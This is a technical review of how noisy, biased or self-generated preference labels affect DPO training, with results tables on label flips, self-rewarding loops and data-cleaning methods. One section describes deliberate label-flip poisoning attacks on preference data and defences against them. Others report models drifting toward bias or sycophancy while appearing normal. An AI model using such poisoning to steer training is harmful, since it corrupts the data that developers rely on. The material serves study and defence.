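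Training length matters because flipped labels do most of their damage once margins are large. Chowdhury and colleagues stopped after 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through their data. In the Plasma Plan experiment, the researchers compared the last four saved versions of each model and kept the one the AI judge preferred, which can hide harm that appears late in training.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of methods. On Plasma Plan without added flips, cDPO predicted the judge's preferences more accurately than DPO did, on average across pairs from several sources. But the plans cDPO generated won only 76% of comparisons, against 83% for DPO's.

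### Errors that follow a surface feature

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of noise at the same noise rate, and concluded that the rate determines the harm. But the three types are similar. Stochastic and Gaussian noise both make errors more likely when the two responses are close in quality, and their error curves are almost the same. With all three types, the better response in every pair is still more likely to be labelled as preferred as long as the noise rate is below 50%, and none of them favours a surface feature such as length.

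Gao and colleagues used Gaussian noise to represent the mistakes of a reward model. They drew the noise independently of the response's content, so the errors had no pattern that DPO could learn. A real reward model tends to repeat its mistakes, for example by overrating every response with a long list. Their result therefore applies to noise without such a pattern and provides little evidence about systematic bias.

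Cho and colleagues tested a biased error directly. Following the set-up of Wu and colleagues, they trained Pythia-2.8B on versions of Anthropic-HH with either random label flips or flips that depended on length and taught the model that shorter responses were better. The table shows accuracy on the test pairs. GAPO is the method that Cho and colleagues propose.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
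|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels by length lowered DPO's accuracy by 11.6 points, while flipping 40% at random lowered it by only 6.3. The figures have no margins of error, and DPO's slight recovery at 20% suggests that some are off by a few points. But the gap between the two kinds of flip is too wide and consistent to dismiss.

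Suppose the longer response is chosen in half of the original pairs. Flipping 10% of all pairs, always in favour of the shorter response, raises the shorter response's share of wins from 50% to 60%, and flipping 40% raises it to 90%. The correct labels depend on many qualities, from factual accuracy to tact, whereas every added error fits the same simple rule, that the shorter response is better. A model that followed only this rule would agree with about 50% of the original test labels, or slightly fewer if they favour longer responses.

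Dr. DPO, a remedy for random flips, did worse than DPO when 20% of labels were flipped by length. At 40%, its accuracy was 44.9%, worse than guessing. Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels that contradict what the model has already learned, so once the model has learned to prefer short responses, the method reduces the influence of correct labels that favour long ones.

At each training step, GAPO slightly changes the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the current batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. When labels were flipped by length, GAPO worked better than the alternatives at moderate flip rates, but no better than DPO at 40%.

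GAPO's weights are also a poor guide to which labels are wrong. In a test with 20% of labels flipped at random, 30.1% of the labels were flipped in the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, compared with 16.9% in the fifth with the highest.

### Deliberately chosen flips

An attacker who can alter a dataset may choose label flips that reinforce one another. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study defences against an attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels. In their main experiment, the attacker reverses 30% of 160,000 training comparisons. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are.

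The models in this experiment are much simpler than language models. They choose among candidate responses using fixed numerical features, and training adjusts only the weights of these features. The researchers measure damage as the KL divergence between the model trained on clean labels and the one trained on altered labels, so zero means the attack had no effect.

When the attacker concentrated on the most influential pairs, DPO ended with a divergence of 0.155. Discarding the most influential 30% of pairs before training reduced this to 0.018, and giving them a lower weight instead reduced it to 0.064. This is the ideal case for the defence, because the discarded pairs are the same kind that the attacker altered.

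Another attack steered the model towards behaviour chosen by the attacker. Against this attack, the researchers combined removing influential pairs with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The divergence was 0.118, only 9% lower than with the penalty alone. A defence that nearly cancels one attack can therefore add little against another with the same number of flips.

The defence requires the developer to set an upper limit on the number of altered labels without knowing how many there are. If the limit is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards good data. Across three datasets, combining the penalty with removing or down-weighting influential pairs gave a lower divergence than DPO when the attacker altered 20 to 30% of labels. When the attacker altered fewer labels, the defence could do more harm than the altered labels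 did.

A model can diverge far from a clean model without giving worse answers, or diverge only slightly and become unsafe on one subject. The divergence results therefore cannot show how many points of win rate a full-sized language model would lose in an attack.

### Original errors, biased scorers and small models

Experiments that flip existing human labels add errors to data that already contains some. If about 24.5% of the labels in Anthropic-HH are already wrong, as the earlier estimate from disagreement rates suggests, adding 20% random flips raises the error rate to about 35%, and adding 40% raises it to about 45%. These totals are lower than the sum of the two rates because flipping a wrong label makes it right.

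Wu and colleagues take Dr. DPO's lead on unflipped Anthropic-HH data as a sign that the original labels are noisy. The audits support that conclusion, but the lead is weak evidence for it. Dr. DPO also reduces the weight of correct labels to which the model assigns low probability, which could improve its accuracy by, for example, reducing overfitting.

Gao and colleagues avoid errors in the original labels by relabelling every pair with their gold model. But they trained that model on human preferences, so it may have learned the labellers' bias towards long answers. If it did, a DPO model that learns the same bias gets a higher win rate, because the gold model also judges the results. The results therefore show harm only when it lowers the gold model's scores.

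The Plasma Plan experiment relies even more heavily on one model family. PaLM 2-L wrote one plan in every training pair, as well as the plans that the trained model was compared against. Its instruction-tuned version labelled the pairs, helped select the final model and judged the outcome. In a separate check, PaLM 2-L agreed with people on 81.3% of comparisons between plans from PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5. That rate is respectable, but the other 18.7% could still reflect a consistent bias.

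Gao and colleagues also added only one type of noise at a time, whereas real datasets mix accidental mistakes, differences in taste and systematic bias. They expect their results to hold for other language models and similar training methods, but did not test this.

Most of the models are small by current standards, and the largest with a stated size in these flip tests has seven billion parameters. Larger models could tolerate flips better or worse. They may separate good responses from bad ones more clearly, which would help, but they can also memorise individual pairs more easily, including the flipped ones.

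## Experiments in which models label their own training data

In the flip experiments, the researchers chose the errors, which stayed fixed throughout training. When a model labels its own data, each round of training also changes the labeller, so errors can grow from one round to the next.

### One round of self-labelling

A round starts with a model that can already follow instructions. The developer samples several responses to each prompt (four to sixteen in the main experiments) and has the same model score them. The highest-scoring response is labelled as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The developer trains the model on these pairs with DPO, and the trained model writes and scores the responses for the next round.

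The scores can come from prompting the model to judge each response, or from its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which requires no judging skill.

### Why errors compound

Suppose the developer uses the implicit reward, and the margin of response A over response B is m. The model's own estimate of the chance that A is better is σ(m). If the developer drew labels at random with this probability, a label for A would push the margin up with weight σ(−m), and a label for B would push it down with weight σ(m). The average push would be

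σ(m) · σ(−m) − σ(−m) · σ(m) = 0.

The model would learn nothing, on average, from labels exactly as uncertain as its own predictions. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *CREAM* that a model trained to reproduce its own reward gaps already has a loss of zero if left unchanged.

In practice, developers always mark the higher-scoring response as chosen. The label then favours A if the margin m is positive and B if it is negative, and training pushes m further in the same direction, even if that direction is wrong. The strength of this push is σ(−|m|), which never reaches zero and is greatest for the closest pairs, where the model's scores give the least evidence of which response is better.

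For example, suppose A and B are the only plausible responses to a prompt and B is better, but the model slightly prefers A. The reference model produces both equally often, β is 0.5, and each round of training raises the margin by 1.

| | Margin of A over B | Model's estimate that A is better | Share of A among its responses | Chance that two samples include both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 48% |
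| After round 1 | 1.2 | 77% | 92% | 15% |
| After round 2 | 2.2 | 90% | 99% | 2% |

Two rounds of self-labelling turn the model's slight mistaken preference for A into a strong one. A correct label for B would now have nine times the weight of another self-generated label for A, but the model hardly ever writes B, so few pairs could receive such a label.

In practice, training on one preference pair also changes the margins on others, because all pairs share the model's parameters. If the model ranks most of a group of similar pairs correctly, training on those can reverse the few wrong margins, which is how self-labelling can improve a model at all. When most of the group is ranked wrongly, the same process reverses the correct margins.

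The push also averages zero only if the reference model stays the same. Some methods replace it after every round, which resets all margins to zero. Labels drawn from the previous round's margins would then push the model further in the direction it last moved, even if the developer drew them at random.

When a model labels pairs through a separate judging prompt, the label no longer depends directly on the margin. A model that is more likely to write A may still correctly label B as better when asked to assess both, and training on that label corrects the margin. This works where checking an answer is easier than producing it, but a model that has learned a false date will probably both write it and label it correct. DPO also changes the judge, since the same parameters generate and assess the answers.

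### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced a loop in which a model is prompted to judge its own responses and then trained on the resulting preferences. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging, keeping only judgements whose scores agreed with human rankings. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each response three times, giving up to five points each time. The researchers averaged the three scores and discarded pairs with equal averages. The first DPO round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

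| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average response length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one DPO round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two DPO rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but responses also became 2.3 times as long. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have influenced the result. Their judging prompt may also have encouraged longer answers, because it awards a point for answering "directly and comprehensively". In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later versions by a growing margin, but they too may have liked longer answers.

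Scores on questions with checkable answers mostly fell over the two rounds. Accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 53.1% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, from 35.5% to 31.9% on the factual questions of Natural Questions, and from 60.3% to 57.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It stayed at about 69% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The researchers consider these results roughly stable and note that their training prompts had little to do with such tests. The self-made labels seem to have improved how the model presents information without adding to its knowledge.

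The model's judgement improved mainly because of human information. The judging examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, while two rounds of self-labelling added only 3 percentage points. The process also relied on other models. One wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions during training to decide when to stop, which could have limited the harm from bad labels.

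### Overconfident labels in smaller models

Wang and colleagues tested self-labelling on versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 with about seven billion parameters. Prompting models of this size to judge their own responses worked poorly, and performance fell in the first round, so they ranked five responses per prompt by implicit reward instead. The table shows average accuracy on five question-answering tests for ordinary self-labelling and their own method, CREAM.

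| DPO rounds | Llama-3, ordinary | Llama-3, CREAM | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% | | |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% | | |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% | | |

Wang and colleagues argue that labels are overconfident when two responses are about equal in quality. To estimate how reliable the labels are, their method, CREAM, ranks the same responses with both the current model and the previous round's version. C is the share of response pairs that both versions rank in the same order, averaged over all prompts. CREAM then trains with conservative DPO (cDPO), using 1 − C as the flip rate, so each label has a weight of C and the reversed label 1 − C.

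Under ordinary self-labelling, successive versions of the model put only 39% of response pairs in the same order after the first round and 46% after the second, compared with 50% for random rankings. They chose the same best and worst responses for 3% and then 12% of prompts, compared with 5% by chance. Many of the labels therefore seem to have been close to arbitrary, but DPO treated them as certain. The models were not simply becoming surer of fixed mistakes, as in the example with A and B.

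CREAM's first round is less clear, because one table in the paper gives an average C of 0.73 for that round and another gives 0.39. If training used 0.39, the reversed labels had 61% of the weight, and the loss pushed the model against its own ranking instead of just softening that ranking.

Agreement between versions is also a poor measure of accuracy. In the second round, CREAM's versions agreed on 92% of response pairs, but its models ranked no more than 70% of test pairs correctly. A comparison experiment replaced the model's own scores with those of an outside reward model, supplemented by the correct answers from the training tasks. This raised Llama-2 to 59.4% after two rounds, compared with 50.5% for CREAM. Consistency kept Llama-2, the weaker model, from collapsing but could not make up for its lack of knowledge. For Llama-3, CREAM did slightly better than the outside scores.

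### Correcting the preference for length

Chen and colleagues, whose implicit reward strongly favoured longer answers, call their self-labelling method DICE. It subtracts a length penalty from each response's score:

β log(π/π_ref) − α|y|.

DICE sets α, the weight of its length penalty, so that chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same average length. With α = 0.023, the average difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21. DICE applies the penalty when selecting the chosen and rejected responses, so developers can tune it without retraining the model, whereas Park and colleagues put their length penalty in the DPO loss.

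The table shows one round with Zephyr-7B, which had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for an AI judge's preference for longer answers.

| Length penalty α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-labelling | 12.7% | 10.7% | |
| 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
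| 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

Without the penalty, self-labelling raised the raw win rate by almost 5 points but the length-controlled rate by less than 1 point, so most of the apparent improvement was probably due to length. Doubling the penalty made answers too short and lowered both rates.

The full method also takes half of the training pairs from the original preference data, to keep the model from relying entirely on its own judgement. Two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for Llama-3-8B. Using a judging prompt instead gave 14.1% for Zephyr and 21.8% for Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues suspect that the prompt's whole-number scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate good answers.

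On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. This suggests that a DPO-trained model can judge its own responses relatively well. The researchers found no further improvement after three rounds.

The length penalty depends on the developer's belief that better answers should not be longer on average. It cannot correct a bias that nobody has thought to measure, and it can reject a longer answer even when it is the better one.

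### More confidence without more accuracy

Later researchers have tried to make the judge more reliable. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses two judging prompts and trains the model's internal scoring methods to agree. Like CREAM, this training can reduce arbitrary verdicts, but the model can still make the same mistake under each prompt.

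In a theoretical analysis, *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the model's log-probability as the reward, so the more likely the model is to write a response, the higher that response scores. With β = 1, the exact solution squares the odds between any two responses in every round. If the model initially gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, the first answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct.

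The analysis counts a round as a failure on a prompt if the trained model gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half. For some difficult problems, any method's failure rate after one round is at least of the order of

√(κ log|Π| / n),

where n is the number of samples, |Π| is the number of candidate models and κ is the average of 1/(probability of the favourite response) for the starting model. An unsure starting model has a large κ and needs many samples. Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of κ shrinks exponentially over further rounds. This explains how a model can become stable and decisive from a poor start, but the theorem does not require its favourite responses to be right.

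*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which models earn reward for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Training improves reasoning at first, but accuracy eventually falls while the reward approaches its maximum, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. This collapse appears only when training covers many problems, because the problems share parameters. Sharing can average out errors, but it can also spread a small shift towards one answer from some problems to others. In a small language model, removing the direction these shifts share prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

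In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), another study of reinforcement learning, self-assessed rewards became noisier during training and drifted towards rewarding wrong answers. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones, which only weakened the learning signal.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether a trait grows when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly stayed the same or faded. Where they did grow, the text tended to collapse into repeated fragments or strings of emoji, which is easy to notice. Continual DPO was the only method tested that could make a model considerably more biased while still appearing to work normally. The paper explains that this form of DPO keeps training the model to resemble its predecessor more and the original model less.

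### Labels from weaker models and hurried people

Using a separate, fixed judge prevents the labeller from changing along with the model, but that judge may make consistent mistakes. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this by having small models supervise larger ones. In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to mathematics problems from GSM8K, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from them through supervised fine-tuning. A second copy of the small model, trained as a judge, then compared the larger model's answers for several rounds of DPO.

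The larger model became more accurate than its small teacher after supervised fine-tuning, but DPO added little or nothing in mathematics, database programming and safe instruction following. On GSM8K, one round of DPO gave an accuracy of 32% with all the judge's labels and 36% with only the most confident 15%. Even with this filter, accuracy fell in each later round.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting requirements for β. The larger model had learned mistakes from the small model's solutions, and correcting them required large changes and therefore a low β. But a low β also let DPO learn the judge's mistakes. A high β limited this damage but kept the model close to its flawed starting point. When the researchers labelled the pairs using the correct answers, DPO did improve the model, and lower values of β worked better.

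Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the fine-tuning data. The researchers split the example solutions in half, train a model on each half, and have each model write new solutions for the other half. A new solution replaces the old one if the judge prefers it, with at most 15% of the data replaced per round. They then train a new model on the revised data instead of starting from the previous model's parameters.

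| Method, GSM8K | Accuracy after round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Conservative DPO (cDPO) | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO (rDPO) | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

The methods designed for noisy labels did not prevent DPO's decline in performance. cDPO reduced the decline but rDPO did not, as one would expect if the judge's errors were systematic, because rDPO also amplifies biased preferences. The judge was still useful in label refinement, since performance fell on every task when the researchers replaced old solutions without using it.

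They also ran two rounds with people, who had one to two minutes to write each answer and about 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. Label refinement again did better. DPO improved quickly and then levelled off with a low β, and improved slowly with a high β. The results looked most like the simulations with poor example answers but reliable comparisons, so even hurried people seem to have compared these fairly simple answers well. The test is therefore better evidence about the effect of poor example answers than about the effect of poor preference labels.

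### Why imperfect pairs can still help

DPO can also work well with labels that no capable judge has checked. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference pair can improve a model even if both responses are worse than the model's own, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in a useful way.

In one experiment, Tülu-3-8B was trained on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. Its average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0. GPT-4o disagreed with 19.5% of the labels based on model size, but relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave 62.9. Errors in individual labels apparently averaged out, because the larger model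 was better overall.

Training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 also raised its average score on eight tests, from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the loss with reversed labels suggests that the difference in quality between the two models' responses mattered.

Geng and colleagues also prove a result for a simple classifier that helps explain when such pairs are safe. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and more accurate models point closer to the true direction. Training the student to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. This difference points partly towards the truth, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. It also contains the teachers' errors, which do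 the most harm when they match the student's own, but unrelated errors rarely match when there are many dimensions.

If the student is also the stronger teacher, this protection disappears, since its errors match its own exactly. Let a₀ and a_r be the cosines of the angles between the true direction and the directions of the student and the weaker model, both positive. The theorem's condition then requires the correlation between their errors to exceed

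[a_r / √(1 − a_r²)] / [a₀ / √(1 − a₀²)].

For a student with 86% accuracy and a weaker model with 75%, the threshold is about 0.47. The weaker model must make many of the student's mistakes in a stronger form, so that moving the student away from the weaker model also moves it away from its own mistakes. Two models from related families may well meet this condition.

The same mechanism can amplify a feature unrelated to quality. In another test, Geng and colleagues trained a model that normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. The chosen responses had three headings and the rejected ones had two. After DPO, the model averaged 81.1 headings per answer and made nearly every word a heading, because the training had favoured more headings rather than a target of three. The Olmo 3 model may have become more sycophantic in the same way, and tests of knowledge and mathematics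 might not reveal such a change.

Improving the chosen responses does not always help. Tülu's scores fell when a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the chosen responses and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter one supplied the rejected responses. The probabilities Tülu assigned to both responses also fell during this training. The researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own.

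### Errors that outside information can catch

A label from an outside source can correct a mistake that a model makes consistently, if the source does not make the same mistake. In mathematics or programming, the source can be a known answer or a test of the code. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used known answers to correct a limited number of a model's own labels in reinforcement learning. Correcting the labels that would most change the training signal gave large gains, while correcting labels chosen at random or by the spread of the model's answers did not prevent collapse. Because the selection relied on the true answers, the result does not show how easily a developer could find the most useful labels to correct without them.

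On questions without a checkable answer, a second AI judge that also overrates long, flattering answers will agree with the first model's biased labels. Human labels, including those used in debiased DPO, help only where people do not make the same error.

An outside labeller also cannot choose a response that is missing from the data. In the example with A and B, only about one pair in forty would still contain both responses after two rounds. In the other pairs, both responses would almost always be A, so even a perfect judge would have little to correct. Reusing the original preference pairs, as DICE does, or adding responses from other models can bring the better answer back.

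## Tests of cleaning and correction on real preference data

Researchers judge a repair of real preference data by its results, because they have no list of the wrong labels to check it against. They train one model with ordinary DPO on the original data and another on repaired data or with a corrected loss, then compare the two. These comparisons also give evidence about which kinds of error the data contains. A method that flips suspect labels should help most where many labels are the wrong way round, and a method that discards pairs without a clear winner should help most where such pairs are common. The evidence is indirect, because a repair can also affect the results by changing the mix of prompts, the size of the dataset or how far training moves the model.

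### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Each method combines a rule for finding suspect pairs with a treatment, which either removes the pairs or flips their labels. The rules fall into five groups:

- **One AI judge.** GPT-4o scores both responses, and a pair is suspect if the rejected response scores higher.
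- **Reward gap.** Eight reward models train on the dataset itself, as in the audit by Wang and colleagues, and the pairs with the lowest average gap are suspect.
- **Voting.** Six public reward models score each pair. In one version a pair is suspect if all six prefer the rejected response, in the other if at least four do.
- **Prompt tags.** A tagging model describes each prompt, and the method keeps about 6,000 prompts with either the most tags or the most varied ones. It ignores the labels.
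- **Instruction-following difficulty.** A language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict a response. One version looks only at the chosen response, while others compare the chosen response with the rejected one.

Yeh and Li applied the methods to Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses to harmful prompts. For each version of the data, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers. Scores are comparable only within a column.

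| Suspect pairs | Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o opposes the label | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o opposes the label | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Lowest reward gaps | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest reward gaps | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
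| All six reward models oppose the label | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models oppose the label | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| At least four of six oppose the label | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| At least four of six oppose the label | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Prompts with few tags | Remove | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompts with repeated tags | Remove | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
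| Difficulty of the chosen response | Remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap between responses | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty gap between responses | Flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing the pairs in which most of the reward models scored the rejected response higher was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 26 of 28 tests with seven other training algorithms. With four other base models, it raised the score in every test on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight tests on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

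That pattern is consistent with the audits. Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF both contain many harmful prompts, and both responses to such a prompt may be bad. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, and the public version of HelpSteer2 excludes the most contested pairs, so a filter may have less to remove from either dataset.

The benchmark also provides some evidence that random flips are not the main problem. rDPO, the loss that corrects for random flips, scored below ordinary DPO on all four original datasets. Removing the pairs that the majority flagged as suspect raised rDPO's scores on all four.

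### Why removal usually beats flipping

Yeh and Li tested five of the rules, both by removing the suspect pairs and by flipping their labels. Removal gave the higher score in 16 of 20 comparisons. If every pair has a better response and more than half of the suspect labels are wrong, flipping makes most of them correct, so it should usually beat removal. The success of removal therefore suggests that many suspect labels are not simply reversed.

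Yeh and Li reached the same conclusion by reading examples. They compared 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote marked as suspect with 50 that it kept. Many of the suspect pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses were usually generic or invented, so the model learned little from the pair in either order. Some of the suspect labels were correct, so flipping them created new errors.

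One of the exceptions also fits this explanation. On Anthropic-HH, flipping the labels that all six reward models contradicted gave a score of 6.84, while removing those pairs gave 6.28. In the earlier relabelling of that dataset, labels contradicted by every reward model and by new annotators were mostly plain mistakes, which flipping corrects.

The largest changes in score, on PKU-SafeRLHF, are harder to interpret. Flipping the labels that a majority vote marked as suspect cut the score from 6.32 to 3.18. Removing only the pairs marked unanimously cut it to 3.27, but removing every pair marked by a majority, which includes the unanimous ones, raised it to 8.48. Label quality alone is unlikely to explain why removing a few pairs halved the score while removing more raised it. Unstable training could explain it, since the table does not average over repeated runs.

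In this benchmark, flipping also affects the fine-tuning stage that precedes DPO. That stage trains the model to imitate the chosen responses in the cleaned data, so flipping a label trains it to imitate a response that was originally rejected. If both responses in a pair are harmful, removing the pair keeps the model from imitating either one. Some of removal's advantage may therefore come from fine-tuning.

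The gains may be due to better prompts, which can apparently improve a model even if the share of wrong labels stays the same. The methods based on prompt tags kept about 6,000 of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic-HH, without checking any labels, and raised the score from 6.00 to more than 6.7. On UltraFeedback, however, the same methods lowered the score.

### Why several judges may work better than one

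Yeh and Li argue that a committee removes pairs of equally bad responses more often than a single judge does, because those pairs receive mixed votes. Their voting rule does not have this effect if the votes are random. A single judge that guesses opposes the label half the time, but at least four of six judges guessing independently oppose it only 34% of the time.

A committee of reward models helps when each member makes random mistakes about pairs with a clear winner. If six models each rank such pairs correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority rule catches 90% of the wrong labels and removes only 2% of the correct ones. A single model would catch 80% of the wrong labels and remove 20% of the correct ones. Voting does not protect against a bias that the models share.

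### Using perplexity to find reversed labels

Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, propose a method called PerpCorrect that tries to find reversed labels and flip them back. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model considers a text. For each pair it calculates

D = log perplexity(prompt and chosen response) − log perplexity(prompt and rejected response).

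A high D means that the model considers the chosen response less likely than the rejected one, which may indicate a reversed label. Before preference training, D hardly distinguishes correct labels from reversed ones, so the method first trains a helper model:

1. Train a copy of the language model with DPO on about 50 pairs that someone has checked.
2. Calculate D for every pair in the dataset and fit two bell curves to the values, one for correct labels and one for reversed labels.
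3. Retrain the helper on the checked pairs plus the most extreme pairs from the dataset, after flipping those with the highest D. Repeat this for several rounds and keep the round in which the curves overlap least.
4. Flip every label whose D lies above the point where the two curves cross, then train the final model on the corrected data.

The fitted curves are mirror images. This is reasonable for random flips, because reversing a label changes D to −D and every kind of pair is equally likely to be flipped. If errors occur mainly in one kind of pair, such as those with long responses, the two groups need not mirror each other.

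Kong and colleagues tested PerpCorrect on HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic-HH with better chosen responses. With 40% of labels flipped, a Llama-2-7B model trained with DPO ranked 53% of test pairs correctly without correction and 95% with it. On OASST1, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, the smaller model phi-2 improved from 52% to 68% at the same flip rate. Accuracy on HH-Golden fell to 81% when PerpCorrect used ten checked pairs instead of 50.

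All of these experiments randomly flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. They show that PerpCorrect can undo such flips, but none included training on unaltered data, so they give little evidence of how many real labels need flipping.

### Down-weighting, filtering and new responses

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, extend their search for a noise-tolerant loss with a method that needs neither checked pairs nor an outside scorer. ROPO first trains the model with a weighted sum of the DPO loss and the symmetric loss σ(−m):

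[4α / (1 + α)²] · [−log σ(m) + α σ(−m)].

With ROPO's default α = 14, a label's gradient weight falls from about 1 at a margin of zero to 0.39 at a margin of −3, whereas under DPO it would rise from 0.5 to 0.95. ROPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs with margins near zero and reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model's preferences.

After a round of training, ROPO discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then has the model write new responses to the prompts from those pairs, so that the prompts aren't lost. It pairs each new response with one of the original responses, always marks the new one as rejected, and keeps the candidate pair with the lowest loss. Training then continues on the revised data.

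On unaltered data, ROPO beat DPO in all six comparisons. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, ROPO's win rate against a fixed opponent was 91.1%, compared with 90.6% for DPO. With the same model, ROPO's win rate against the preferred summaries in a dataset of Reddit posts was 79%, compared with 63% for DPO. Liang and colleagues take the larger gains as a sign that the original datasets contain considerable noise.

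A test of ROPO's parts on UltraFeedback weakens that inference. The table shows Mistral-7B's win rates as each part is added.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The loss and the filter help when the researchers add flipped labels. On the original data, together they did slightly worse than DPO, and ROPO did better than DPO only when it also used the new responses. New responses can improve a model even when the old labels are correct, so ROPO's lead on the original data does not show that it found many wrong labels. The differences on that data are also small, and the DPO score there comes from a model that another group published.

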